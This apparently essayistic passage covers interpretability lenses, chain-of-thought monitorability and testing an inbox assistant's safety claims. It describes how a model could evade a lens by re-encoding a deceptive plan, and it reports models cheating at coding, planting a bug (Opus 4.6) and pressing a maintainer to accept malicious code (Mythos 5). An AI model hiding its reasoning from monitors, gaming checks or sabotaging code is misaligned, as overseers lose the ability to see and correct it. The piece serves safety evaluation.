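That method trained the model on what it would say, not on the lens's readings. Training directly against the lens would be riskier. If developers penalised a model whenever "deceive" appeared in its workspace, the model could avoid the penalty either by no longer planning to deceive or by representing the plan in a form the lens can't read, perhaps spread over several tokens. The penalty would fall to zero in both cases, and developers couldn't tell from the lens which had happened.

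Researchers have a similar worry about the reasoning that models write out before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations recommended monitoring this text for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warned that its usefulness may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. That usefulness may already be declining. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

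One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Lindsey cites the same trend as a reason to monitor internal activity directly. But this makes it more important not to make the internal signals unreliable by training on them.

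A representation that training has targeted can still be trustworthy, but the model's developers have to show this again after each round of training. They can keep some measures out of training and check whether these agree with the ones they trained on. They can also repeat the interventions to check that removing the representation still changes behaviour. In the model that cheated at coding, safety training reduced both the suspicious words and the misbehaviour but did not eliminate either. As far as we can tell, the lens stayed informative in that case, and nobody had trained the model to produce particular lens readings.

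### What the word "attention" suggests

Some of the risk comes from vocabulary. *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts on Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) compares average attention weights under biased and unbiased prompts, and describes this as examining how the model "pays its attention to each option". The phrase is harmless shorthand among engineers, but in ordinary use paying attention can imply concern, as when a parent pays attention to a child's cough. A customer who reads that an assistant pays attention to emergencies may therefore think that it is concerned about them.

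One way to resist this is to replace the word with the measurement. "Several heads put a third of their weight on the token 'stroke'" is a sound finding, but nobody would rely on it in an emergency. McDermott warned programmers about wishful mnemonics, and his warning applies with more force to safety claims, because the people who read them usually can't look at the code.

Readings of the workspace can mislead in a similar way, because the lens outputs ordinary English words. In another audit, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to plant one. "Panic" appeared in the lens at the moment of the decision. This shows only that the model's activity at that point made it more disposed to produce that word, though readers can easily take it as an expression of panic. The word may have reflected a description of the situation, a state that works somewhat like panic, or something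 else.

Avoiding all psychological words would mislead people in the other direction. If we say only that Mythos 5 was producing tokens, we leave out that it was pressing a software maintainer to accept malicious code, which anyone trying to stop it would need to know. Where interventions have shown that a representation of a goal steers a model's choices, we can reasonably talk about a goal. We can also reasonably use the word "attention" if we make clear whether we mean weights, influence on the output, the workspace or what the system did. None of these meanings includes caring, and even full human attention doesn't require it, since a con artist can give a victim full attention without caring about them.

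### What a sound claim about the inbox assistant would report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into numbered claims and lists as a limitation the possibility that awareness of evaluations is more common than Anthropic believes. The company with the inbox assistant could set out its own safety case step by step in a similar way, on a smaller scale.

| What the company has to establish | What it could do | What would count against it |
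|---|---|---|
| The brother's message makes a difference | Change the stroke to a routine check-up and leave everything else alone | The assistant warns the woman either way |
| The model represents the emergency as important | Read the workspace with more than one lens, for many wordings of the message | The same words appear for a receipt from the hospital car park |
| That representation guides the warning | Replace "urgent" with "routine" in the workspace, and replace unrelated words as a comparison | The warning survives the first change, or disappears after both |
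| The assistant will go on giving such warnings | Vary whether the model suspects a test, and try emergencies unlike those in its training | It behaves worse when it takes the messages to be real, or when the emergency is unfamiliar |

If the warning still appears when "urgent" is gone, the assistant may still be reliable. But the company could no longer cite that reading of the workspace as the reason for thinking so, and would have to rely on evidence from behaviour alone. That would be enough for many customers. A reading of the workspace is most useful for judging whether good behaviour in tests is likely to continue in untested situations.

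The company should also publish how many runs it tested and how many of them the assistant failed. To claim a failure rate below one in a thousand, it needs about 3,000 independent runs without a failure, and 3,000 rewordings of one message about a stroke would not be independent. It should count false alarms too, because an assistant could catch every emergency by holding up every booking. Finally, it should disclose which measures it used in training, because those are the most likely to have become unreliable.

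The tests would support a narrower claim than "the assistant attends to emergencies". The claim might be that this version of the assistant, with these tools and instructions, told the woman about a serious emergency before spending her money in all but a stated percentage of cases, and did no worse when it showed no sign of suspecting a test. The company would have to run the tests again if it then changed the model, gave it access to her bank account or rewrote its instructions.
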